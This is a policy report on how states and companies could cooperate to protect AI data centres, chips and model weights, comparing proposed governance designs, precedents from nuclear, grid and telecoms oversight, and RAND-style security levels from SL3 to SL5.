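In the simplest design, a single government works with its own developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a public-private partnership among the United States and its allies, in which governments and companies divide the costs and tasks of a common project. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, want a small defence coalition with looser groups around it. Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to build advanced models together, without the United States or China.

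| Design | Who joins | What they share | Who decides | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single government | One state and the developers under its law | Intelligence, vetting and guards from the state; models and expertise from the developers | That government | Its own law at home, export controls abroad |
| Allied partnership | The United States, close democratic allies and leading companies | Money, chips, staff and access to the finished models | The American government, after consulting the others | Access to advanced chips |
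| Defence coalition with wider circles | The United States and Britain first, then other allies case by case | Threat assessments and countermeasures in the core; safety guidance outside it | Not settled; each state keeps its own regulators | Contracts and national law, perhaps export controls in an outer group |
| Middle-power project | States with strong AI research but too little scale to compete alone | Computing power, researchers, data and the resulting models | Appointed managers, with oversight by the member states | Very little; access could depend on contributions |

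One case is awkward for all of them. Suppose a state hosts several large clusters of American chips, while its companies run joint research with Chinese firms and buy Chinese network equipment. It has broken no rule and wants to keep both relationships. The supplier state cannot easily do without this host's capacity, but cannot be sure where knowledge gained there will end up.

### A single government

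Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities and ranks national projects first for security. A government can impose strict vetting and physical rules on everyone who works on the models. Many American government facilities admit only citizens, while a private American company may not turn away non-citizens unless the government requires it. The ranking is Belfield's own judgement and he gives no measurements for it, but his reasoning is sound, though limited.

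Strict vetting has drawbacks for the leading companies, which recruit from all over the world. Zelikow and colleagues think that enough of these workers must believe their mission makes many countries safer, rather than only advancing one country's interests. Citizenship is also an imperfect test of loyalty. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the American atomic bomb project, was a German-born British citizen, and he is the standard example used to argue against admitting allies. But Belfield points out that several of the project's other spies were Americans.

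A single government's main strength is enforcement, since it needs no treaty. Zelikow and colleagues explain that the Defense Production Act, an American law on industry and national defence, already lets the president demand information, claim chips for a security programme ahead of other customers and make firms take part in it. The government is much less likely to take the companies over completely. Belfield estimates that buying them at market price would cost trillions of dollars.

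Scher and Thiergart (2024), who study international agreements, accept that this design might be enough for a time. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they write that the United States could control the most advanced development through domestic rules if its export controls held and its companies guarded their weights very well. The White House's allegation about Moonshot's chips casts doubt on the first condition, and the reported security ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic cast doubt on the second.

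Under this design, a host government that is difficult to work with does not take part and receives no secret information. The United States, as the supplier, can keep unreleased models at home and attach conditions to any chips it exports. These measures are effective for work that has not yet left the country, but they do much less for clusters already running abroad, where American officials depend on the operator and on the government they excluded.

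### An allied partnership

Belfield's partnership would include countries such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a pilot, the partners would commit to buying the next generation of chips, build one large cluster and train a leading model on it. If the pilot went well, they would do the same with each new generation. Later, chip makers would sell their best products to the partnership first, or even exclusively, which would give private developers a strong reason to join.

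His main precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies in three tiers. A country's tier reflected how much it paid, and affected how much technology it received and how early it got the aircraft. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

Belfield considers making decisions by unanimity, by one vote per state, or by votes weighted by contribution. He expects the United States to reject all three, because each risks either deadlock or the United States being outvoted. More likely, the United States would decide, and the other states would be informed or give advice. They could object and, ultimately, leave.

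Allies would pay for a project in which they have no vote, so the design depends on how badly the United States needs them. Their money may matter less than it seemed to in 2024. Belfield thought a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company" for almost any firm, but Abecassis and colleagues put American companies' expected spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion for 2025 alone. The allies' factories are harder to replace than their money. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML supplies machines for making them.

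The partnership would keep its clusters in the United States, where the national security agencies would defend them. A network of sites in several countries is possible, but Belfield expects it to cost more, run less efficiently and be harder to secure. He cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread out.

Security is weakest after training, when the partners want to use the model. They could access it over a network while the weights stay in the United States, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country. If ten countries receive copies, the model is only as secure as the worst-guarded site. Network access is more secure, but it lets the US government cut off a partner at any time, so allied governments have good reason to ask for the weights.

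Belfield limits the partnership to liberal democracies allied with the United States, which would exclude the difficult host. He would deal with other states through a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, which would deny advanced chips to any country without certified rules for AI development. Its members could also cut off a "compute haven", a country that offers computing power without such rules. Like other export controls, this threat becomes much weaker once the host has its chips. It also targets careless regulation and smuggling, but a host could regulate AI strictly, account for every chip and still share what its engineers had learned with a Chinese partner.

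### A defence coalition with wider circles

Zelikow and colleagues would reserve the most secret work for a core group, which would study what hostile states could do with the most advanced AI and prepare countermeasures. The group might deliberately build models with dangerous abilities to learn how an enemy could use them. It would start with the American and British AI Safety Institutes, as the two governments' testing bodies were then called, which had already begun to test models together. Other allies would join on their merits, and even membership of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would not guarantee a place.

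An intermediary body would work inside the companies and protect their secrets from competitors. It would be separate from the regulators because a company will show much less to a body that might punish it for what it finds.

The coalition's models would need machines, and Zelikow and colleagues expect that only a few governments could take the precautions needed to protect them. Their proposal is explicitly not a plan for where to put data centres. Even allies inside the core would face legal obstacles, such as American arms export rules, which restrict the sharing of military technology with foreigners.

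The essay raises the possibility of a "compute suppliers' group" around the core. The United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the supply of AI hardware outside China. The states that produce leading AI could share its benefits with other countries in return for safeguards on those countries' own AI activities. Export controls might enforce the bargain. Zelikow and colleagues call the idea worth considering but do not endorse it, because governments have not yet settled their relations with the companies that control the technology. They would maintain open scientific exchange with everyone, including those outside the group.

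The proposal would also admit China to a broader suppliers' group, modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, if China set up its own safety institute. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, because American export controls on chips exist largely to hold China back, and a group that included China could hardly use them as its main means of enforcement.

Of the four designs, this one most naturally accommodates the difficult host, which could accept safeguards in return for chips and join the safety discussions without seeing the coalition's secrets. But the people who guard the host's clusters would not see the coalition's warnings either. If the coalition learned that a foreign intelligence service had recruited a technician at the site, the American operator might have headquarters staff with the clearance to receive the warning, but they could not tell the local police why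 they wanted the technician searched. The coalition would have to give the host a version that left out the source and hope that the police acted on it.

### A project by middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues propose a joint project for "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing capacity but not enough to keep up alone. They argue that unless these countries work together, they must either depend on American or Chinese models or fall behind. Members would contribute money, machines, data or people to a few shared facilities. Appointed managers would run the project with some independence, so member states could supervise it without having to agree on everything.

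In this design, membership determines where the work runs. The project would use as little computing power as possible that is located in non-member states or foreign-owned, because an outside operator could copy its data, tamper with its models or switch it off. This rule is sensible, and it guards against the supplier state as well as its rivals, which the American-led designs have no reason to do.

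The project would start far behind the United States. According to data cited by Abecassis and colleagues, in October 2025 the United States had computing capacity equal to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. Five planned European sites, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips, would narrow this gap considerably if they open by 2027 as intended. Abecassis and colleagues also write that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Some of these researchers left for the United States long ago, so the group is better treated as a list of people who could be invited back.

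A more serious weakness, mentioned only in the plan's notes, is that the project relies on advanced hardware sold largely by American companies. The United States would have no seat, but it could stop the project by refusing export licences. The memo also includes no common security standard and no procedure for dealing with a member that leaks. It lists as a benefit that members with different interests would find it hard to keep technology from others. This may well help spread AI's gains, but it makes weights harder to protect, since some members will press for wider access than others consider safe.

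The blueprint would not exclude the difficult host, which could offer clusters and electricity that the project badly needs. Most of the likely members trade with both great powers, so they could hardly reject the host for doing the same. But the US government might refuse to license chips for the project if it included this host, which would hurt every member. The memo suggests flexible levels of participation, from founding members to research partners. The host could join as a research partner, with no core facility and no copy of the weights, but it might not consider that enough in return for its electricity.

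### What rivals can do together

None of the four designs puts China in its inner circle. Belfield says that including an adversary would create an unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft. Still, rivals face some of the same criminals, and each would be in danger if the other lost a powerful model to terrorists. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine which technical work they could share without helping each other too much. They identify four risks:

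- The work may make AI more capable in general, including in dangerous ways.
- It may help the rival that is behind to catch up.
- It may reveal other secrets, such as how a country protects its infrastructure.
- It may give one side a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor, a secret way in, in software that both will use.

Bucknall and colleagues judge that research on verification (ways to check claims about an AI system or a data centre) and writing common protocols carry less risk than the other kinds of work they examined. Writing protocols mostly sets down what both sides already know. They are more wary of shared infrastructure, because people can use the same computers for almost anything, and of joint testing, which can reveal how to get dangerous abilities out of a model. These expert judgements are about AI safety research rather than the defence of data centres,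 though they are useful guidance for it. The paper does not try to estimate the benefits.

Rivals have cooperated this way before by limiting what each could learn. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution.

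Protecting model weights could work in a similar way. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint research on encryption for large models, common specifications for the hardware that holds the keys, and ways for an outsider to confirm that a site is secure without seeing the weights. Each side would then build its own version and keep the details to itself. To guard against backdoors, the sides would develop verification tools in the open and pay people who found flaws. That should work better for software than for chips, which are much harder for outsiders to examine.

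Intelligence agencies may have a different objection, because if both sides guard their weights better, each will find it harder to spy on the other's models. Whether a government wants to help its rival improve its security depends on whether it worries more about what the rival is building or about who might steal it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recommends bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety, which would be a safer way to begin. This would not secure anything by itself, but it would reveal little and help each side find out what the other is willing to discuss.

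### Guarding chips together

Scher and Thiergart propose that data centre operators and their countries cooperate to prevent theft. They think chip theft is probably much easier to stop than weight theft. A thief has to carry a chip out of the building and leaves an empty slot behind, but can copy weights without removing the original.

The method needs no new technology. Each country declares its data centres and registers the chips in them, and inspectors visit to check a random sample. Cameras and controls at the perimeter make sure nothing leaves between visits. Chips that report their own location would make this less intrusive, but in 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions were at least two years away.

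Politics is a bigger problem. Scher and Thiergart assume that the great powers have already agreed to limit AI development and want to check each other's compliance, so both sides would want every chip accounted for. Today, the United States is trying to keep chips away from Chinese developers who badly want them, so China has little reason to help protect them. Joint protection of chips is therefore more likely to follow a wider agreement than to lead to one.

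*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts an agreement with both the United States and China on its executive council and a limited number of parties so that it can act quickly. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands if the parties could monitor them. According to the draft, sites with more than 100,000 H100s or their equivalent are hard to hide. Small sites are easier to hide, and a set of 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in mid-2025. The two governments are still far from such an agreement. In September 2026 they announced a channel for AI incidents, but this did not establish data centre inspections.

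For the difficult host, a chip count could come sooner. The host's ties to both the United States and China might even help, because each has some reason to want an accurate record of the chips there. The United States would be very unlikely to accept Chinese inspectors, who could learn about the site's hardware and security systems while counting, a danger Bucknall and colleagues also raise. Inspectors from a third country could do the count instead, with access to the racks and exits but not to the models. The count would show the supplier state whether the chips were still in the building, though not what the host's engineers tell their Chinese partners. If the host refused even a count, the supplier state would have a good reason to stop sending more chips.

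## Choosing an institution from the models of other sectors

Once the parties to a shared data centre agree to cooperate, they need someone to inspect it and a way to act on a bad result. Four arrangements from other sectors are useful precedents: peer review among nuclear power companies, treaty duties on states that hold nuclear material, binding standards for an electricity grid that crosses a border, and a British centre that examined a Chinese company's telecoms equipment.

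*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that work on domestic AI safety rules is quite optimistic about building on proven frameworks from nuclear power and other high-risk sectors. Some of that optimism may not apply to security, because the nuclear power industry developed peer review to prevent accidents, not to stop thieves who look for the weakest site.

### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

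The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led American power companies to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A presidential commission had concluded that meeting the regulator's requirements was not enough and that the industry should police its own standards, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. INPO has 22 members, who fund it through membership fees, and every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has remained a member. It employs 300 people and has about 60 more on loan from the industry, according to Gallier's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

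When GAO reviewed INPO in 1991, INPO teams were visiting each plant about every 17 months. They judged the plant against INPO's own objectives, which are broader and more demanding than the legal minimum, and INPO gave the plant a confidential rating.

INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant. It relies first on embarrassment, because the chief executives of the member companies learn how one another's plants have done. Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, called their involvement the key to INPO's success (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). A bad inspection can also cost a plant's owner money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the plant owners it covers, sells cover only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums (Trout, *When Does Regulation by Insurance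 Work?*, 2025). If all this fails, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can revoke the plant's licence. Trout describes a case in which INPO got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO's founding. The NRC's chair told Camacho that INPO's process is far more intrusive than anything his own agency does. Claims Journal reports that American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent by the late 2000s. But the accident also brought stricter regulation, and operators gained decades of experience, so these figures don't isolate INPO's contribution. MIT research from 1998, which Camacho cites, comes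 closer to doing so by modelling INPO's effects, and it found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

That finding helps explain why the companies tolerate the inspections. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a utility that takes INPO's advice can expect to make more money. A developer that protects its weights to SL4 works more slowly and earns no comparable income. Peer review should therefore be better at keeping shared data centres running than at protecting the secrets they hold.

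INPO does not publish its reports. Its officials told GAO that publication would make staff less candid and push companies to defend themselves and do only the minimum. GAO accepted that the NRC was still doing its own inspections, but found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided against issuing a public notice of a potential safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry in private. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already issued a warning.

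Under rules from August 1990, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors stationed at a plant had to read the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' report on it, but they were not to take a copy or base regulatory action on the report. A supplier state's officials could read a data centre's inspection report on similar terms. They would learn about serious weaknesses without creating another copy that a spy could steal.

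GAO also describes how an NRC team examined the management of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in the summer of 1984 but did not foresee the equipment failures and operator mistakes that later disabled the plant's feedwater system. The NRC then began inspecting safety systems in depth, including the hardware. Reviewers of a data centre could similarly miss weaknesses if they read its security policies but never tested its locks and networks.

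### From one country to all of them

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 persuaded operators elsewhere to copy INPO, and they created the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) on 15 May 1989. WANO now has more than 125 members with over 460 reactors, according to its *Our history*. Its chief executive told World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* that all commercial operators belong to it. In an interview in Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*, another WANO executive credited peer pressure and a sense of collective responsibility for much of its success.

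WANO has weaker sanctions than INPO, which the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* attributes to INPO's position inside a single country's legal and economic system. WANO has still brought operators from rival countries into the same scheme, which would be valuable for shared compute. Gallier reports that INPO and WANO's Atlanta centre work with plants in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and with some in China.

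Getting newcomers to join is harder. Camacho reports that by April 2026 only one of the nine companies in an American pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. A former NRC official told Camacho that new companies haven't seen the benefits and tend to regard INPO as red tape. Some will probably join as they get closer to running a reactor. In July 2026 TerraPower, another developer, became the first advanced reactor company to join as an operating member, according to a forum post (Marlin 2026, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). The leading AI developers have more in common with these start-ups than with the utilities of 1979, so voluntary membership is an unreliable way to protect their models.

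The nearest thing to INPO in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. Trout thinks it has "a very long way to go". Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, they study aviation and nuclear power and argue that voluntary schemes can use companies' own expertise and resources. Both views are compatible with *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four ways of governing the running of AI models and rates pure self-regulation the weakest. Three of the mechanisms it examines need a trusted outsider to certify the result, which companies that only regulate themselves lack. A consortium with independent auditors could do better.

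Even INPO's admirers treat it as an addition to government regulation. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a national commission asked whether the oil industry could create a similar body "as a supplement to government oversight", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

Trout proposes a law that would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual they own, which would set and check standards. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the research. Insurers have no claims history to help them price the theft of a leading model's weights. Trout accepts that the lack of data makes estimates difficult, but he argues that insurers would at least pay attention to rare disasters that optimistic founders neglect. That seems right for fires and equipment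 failures. But ordinary property policies exclude war, so a mutual would have to offer unusual cover to help with attacks like those on Amazon's data centres.

### Treaty duties for states

INPO and WANO put pressure on companies, while the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material puts duties on states. It opened for signature on 3 March 1980 and entered into force on 8 February 1987, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Security* (2026). No single disaster produced it. It mainly covered material in international transport and required states to treat theft of that material as a crime.

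The attacks of 11 September 2001 led states to amend the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says the amendment extended the treaty to nuclear facilities and to nuclear material in domestic use, storage and transport, and strengthened its provisions on sabotage. World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* reports that states must also maintain suitable protection and share information about credible threats of sabotage.

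Each state pays for its own protection and checks its own sites. The treaty provides for no inspections and no fines for poor protection. A government that wants an outside opinion can ask the IAEA for an advisory mission. Experts from other countries visit, compare the state's laws and sites with the treaty and the agency's guidance, and give the government a confidential report. The government decides whether to follow the advice.

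States keep the details of their defences secret, so it is difficult to tell how much safer the treaty has made nuclear material. Its reach is easier to measure, and the amendment has 138 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. But the amendment could take effect only after two thirds of the original treaty's parties had ratified it, which took almost eleven years, from July 2005 to May 2016. World Nuclear News reported at the time that 50 of the original parties had not yet joined the amendment.

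A similar treaty for AI compute could make each host state responsible for protecting the data centres on its territory, even where a leak would do the host little harm. It could also require the host to pass on warnings and help recover stolen chips. Advisory missions would suit a host that wants to reassure developers but won't accept compulsory inspections. They would be much less useful where the host's own intelligence service is the threat, since the host could control what the visitors saw and ignore their recommendations.

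Deciding what the treaty covers would be harder than it was for nuclear material. The convention defines nuclear material by isotope, for example uranium-233, and isotopes don't change. New AI chips come out every year or two, so a list of advanced chips would probably be out of date before enough governments had ratified the treaty. The parties could put the duties in the treaty and the chip list in an annex that they can update without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty.

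Critics of nuclear analogies also object that AI is intangible software. Belfield answers that this may be true of a finished model, but developing one takes hugely expensive equipment and energy. His answer works for data centres and chips, which states can find and guard, but not for model weights that have already been copied outside a data centre.

### Binding rules on a shared grid

The United States and Canada share much of their electricity grid, so a mistake in one country can cut off power in the other. On 14 August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio left about 50 million people in the two countries without electricity. A joint task force recommended making the industry's voluntary reliability standards mandatory, with penalties, and the US Congress passed a law to do so in 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which began as a voluntary industry body,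 became responsible for writing and enforcing the standards under government supervision.

NERC's critical infrastructure protection rules require power companies to sort their systems by how much harm losing each one could cause. For the more important systems, companies must control physical and network access, check the backgrounds of staff, report attacks and plan how to recover. Regional bodies audit the companies. NERC and the regional bodies charge their costs to the electricity industry, so customers end up paying. In the United States, a company that breaks the rules must fix the problem and can be fined more than $1 million a day for each violation.

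The border arrangement is the most useful part for shared compute. American regulators cannot fine a company in Ontario. Canadian provinces regulate electricity themselves, and they adopt and enforce the standards under their own law. Companies on both sides therefore follow much the same rules, and neither country has to let the other's officials punish its firms.

Compulsory rules also expose some failures. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty against a large utility for 127 violations of NERC's security rules. It withheld the company's name to avoid helping attackers. The case shows that audits can uncover problems and lead to serious penalties, but also that the rules did not stop a large company from breaking them repeatedly. It is not evidence of how many attacks the rules have prevented.

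Binding standards usually take years to write, but regulators can speed up the process. In April 2013, gunmen damaged transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. Almost a year later, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which supervises NERC in the United States, gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard. The commission approved the standard in November 2014.

For AI compute, this model best suits countries that trust one another's regulators. They could agree on a single security standard for data centres, and each could penalise its own operators for breaking it. It would be less convincing where an operator has close ties to the host government, because the regulator might have to fine a company its own government favours. Countries that share a grid have a stake in enforcement because blackouts can spread between them, but a leak of AI weights could do most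 of its damage outside the host state, which might therefore have less reason to enforce the standard.

Mandatory rules can encourage companies to do just enough to pass an audit, and INPO worried that publishing its reports would have the same effect. This matters more for AI security than for fire doors or backup generators, because attackers will look for whatever the audit doesn't cover. A binding minimum is still better than nothing at a careless site, and peer reviewers can ask for more at the others.

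### A government inspects a foreign supplier

Britain began inspecting Huawei's products because of a risk, without waiting for an attack. Huawei, a Chinese company, had supplied equipment for important parts of the country's phone networks. In November 2010 the company and the government opened a centre in Banbury to examine its products, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

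Huawei owned the centre and agreed its annual budget. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, approved the programme of work and sponsored the staff's security clearances, which were at the level that members of the intelligence services need. In 2020 the centre had 39 staff and produced 30 reports. The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy and other members from government and the phone companies. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked that the centre could work without undue influence from Huawei's headquarters.

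The board's opinion of Huawei worsened as inspections continued. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board was satisfied that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security. In its report for 2017–18, it could provide "only limited assurance". The 2019 report found more problems in Huawei's engineering, though Li and Soo noted in the South China Morning Post that the board did not blame the defects on Chinese state interference. The report published in 2021 found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and cyber security during 2020.

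The inspectors succeeded in finding problems that a less independent body might have missed or kept quiet, but they only partly succeeded in improving security. Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported in 2020, and by the start of 2021 three quarters of the circuit boards with a particular outdated component had been replaced or updated, or had reached the end of their supported life. However, the centre could not make Huawei write better software in the first place.

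Even with full access to Huawei's source code, inspectors had to establish that it matched the software running in the phone networks. In 2020, a decade after the centre opened, Huawei supplied eight product builds that met this test and promised that all official releases of its network products sold in Britain would meet it from December of that year. A data centre raises the same problem, since an operator could show inspectors one version of its software and run another.

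The audits also found small ways a company could slow an inspector down without refusing anything. Six of Huawei's nine deliveries of requested hardware in 2020 were late, and the letter giving the centre's director authority over money and staff expired before Huawei renewed it. The board was satisfied that the late deliveries had not affected the centre's effectiveness. It was more troubled by a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine.

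The United States then undercut the arrangement by tightening its export rules against Huawei in May 2020. The NCSC feared that the change would keep it from getting enough assurance about some products, and advised phone companies to stop buying them. In July, the British government announced that Huawei equipment would have to be removed from the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027. American sanctions had also made the centre less productive, so Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move it into a new company not on the sanctions list.

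A developer and its home government could ask a foreign operator for a similar centre. The operator would pay for it, the home government would clear the staff and choose what they examined, and the host state would have a seat on the board. The contract should protect the inspectors' budget and deadlines, and the supplier state should make sure its export rules let them work. The developer would need to be able to act on a bad report, at least by refusing to send its next model. That threat would not be very credible if the developer had already moved most of its computing to the operator.

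### Where the analogies break

American reactor owners cooperate because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. AI developers have less reason to fear that a theft from one company would harm the others. If thieves copy one company's model, its competitors may gain customers, and in most countries no regulator can take away a general licence to train AI. Trout argues that an AI disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation. This is plausible for a disaster that kills people, but much less so for a theft that stays secret.

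Governments could try to give operators a shared stake in security. For example, the supplier state could suspend new chip exports to every operator in a host country after a serious breach at any one of them. The operators would then have good reason to check on one another, but also a strong reason to hide breaches, so the rule would need an exception for those that reported promptly. Shared liability isn't certain to work, either. Trout points out that American law had required reactor owners since 1975 to share the cost of a major accident, paying only after it happened, yet they didn't form an effective body to police themselves until Three Mile Island.

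The few leading AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. By contrast, most American utilities in 1979 sold electricity in their own areas and had little to lose by showing a colleague from another state round the control room. An engineer on loan from OpenAI to inspect Anthropic could learn things that would be useful to OpenAI. Having so few developers makes agreement easier to reach but anonymity almost impossible, because everyone can guess which company an example came from. Peer reviewers could avoid some of the danger by examining buildings, staff vetting and backup power, and leaving the code and weights to permanent inspectors who are barred from returning to a developer for some years.

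The technology also changes much faster than reactors or power lines. This is the biggest problem for a treaty and the smallest for peer review, since INPO can change its objectives without a parliament's approval. Inspectors will still struggle to keep up if their experience comes from older machines. INPO has a mild version of this problem with new reactor designs, but its members know years ahead what they will build.

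A theft of weights may go unnoticed, and this is the hardest difference to design around. A stock count eventually reveals a missing container of uranium, and an unplanned reactor shutdown is obvious at once. INPO can use such events to find out whether its advice works. An institution that protects weights would have to test itself, for example by hiring people to attempt break-ins, and treat the results as its main evidence.

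The parties can combine these models, as the United States does for its reactors. Those reactors are subject to treaty duties, a regulator, peer review and a mutual insurer. Which model to set up first depends on the problem at a particular site.

| Problem | Model | What it would need for AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Operators meet the minimum but have stopped improving | Peer review, as in INPO and WANO | Reviewers who won't carry secrets to a rival; a regulator or insurer to back them up |
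| Operators spend too little on preventing breakdowns and fires | Mutual insurance, as in NEIL | Losses that the insurer can price; a rule that operators must buy cover |
| A host state has little reason to protect a foreign developer's model | Treaty duties, as in the nuclear material convention | A list of chips and sites that the parties can update quickly |
| A willing host lacks expertise, or wants to reassure developers | Advisory missions, as from the IAEA | A host that asks for help and acts on it |
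| Friendly countries have different rules for similar sites | Binding standards, as in NERC | Regulators willing to punish their own operators |
| A developer or government depends on a foreign company it does not fully trust | A permanent inspection centre, as for Huawei | Cleared staff, proof of what software is running, and the ability to leave |

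## Setting a common security standard and checking it

Any institution that inspects a shared data centre needs a standard to measure it against. A contract that promises "adequate" security does not provide one, and after a theft each party can claim that it understood the word differently. To turn the promise into a requirement, the parties must specify the asset, the attacker it must withstand, the measure that protects it, the result that counts as a failure, and who runs the tests and how often.

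Many American organisations use SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of its controls have blanks. One control requires an organisation to prevent the removal of data and to test this at a frequency it chooses. Until someone fills in the blanks, two data centres can both comply and still offer very different protection. An overlay provides entries for the blanks and extra guidance for a particular use, and NIST is writing several for AI systems.

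A security standard can require specific measures or results. An inspector can check in minutes that a door is of the specified type, but the door may not be what matters for security in three years. A required result, such as that no single employee can copy the weights, stays useful longer and lets the operator choose the method. But nobody can directly observe the result the parties care about most, that no intelligence service will steal the model, so they have to break it into smaller results that a tester can try to disprove.

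### Controls and timelines for SL3, SL4 and SL5

Each security level is defined by the kind of attacker it should withstand. RAND estimates that reaching SL3 takes about one year and SL4 two to three, while SL5 takes at least five years and requires help from the state. The table's entries for SL3 and SL4 are typical measures, not an official list. Its entries for SL5 follow the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

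| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | A few central, monitored copies; staff use the model through interfaces that resist copying | Encryption even while the model runs; two people approve any direct access | Only tested and signed code runs beside the weights; two people approve sensitive operations |
| Outbound data | Alarms and limits on large transfers | A separate network for the weights, with few exits | No outside connections; hardware caps the flow of data away from the weights |
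| Hardware supply | Known vendors; checks for counterfeits | Chips that prove their identity and software; sealed deliveries | Security features built into the chip; sample testing; the same rules for suppliers' suppliers |
| Staff | Background checks; a programme to spot insider threats | Deeper, repeated vetting; close monitoring of those near the weights | Five tiers of vetting; new checks every 13 months in the top tier |
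| Premises | Guards, cameras and controlled doors | Separately guarded rooms; searches at the exit | Windowless, shielded rooms; nobody inside alone; no wireless devices |
| Time needed | About one year | Two to three years | At least five years, with state help |

A determined company can achieve much of SL3 by reorganising its software and staff within its existing buildings. The higher levels take longer mainly because they depend on other companies' products. Thiergart and colleagues point out that chip makers must include the security features before they finalise a design for manufacture, so a customer who first asks for them when placing an order is years too late. A shared project reaches a given level only when its slowest party does, so a developer that has spent three years preparing for SL4 must still wait for a foreign operator that began last month.

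The levels don't cover a model's design and training methods. RAND has since defined five matching levels for these "insights", which emphasise compartmentalisation, where each employee learns only part of the secret. The framework describes what protection would require without prescribing it. Parties who want to protect training methods should name them separately in the standard.

### The SL5 draft

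Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, dated March 2026, is the most detailed public attempt at a standard for the top security level. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from leading developers, government specialists and data centre companies. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but don't necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. This timeline is faster than RAND's estimate and depends on starting the slowest work now, so this version covers only measures that take years to prepare.

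The draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It proposes a network with no connection to the outside world, where researchers work and AI systems run experiments in confined environments. Inside the network are "weight enclaves", small groups of machines that can read the model weights. Each enclave must be in a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Larger transfers must be made on encrypted drives. Traffic between sites on the wider network passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

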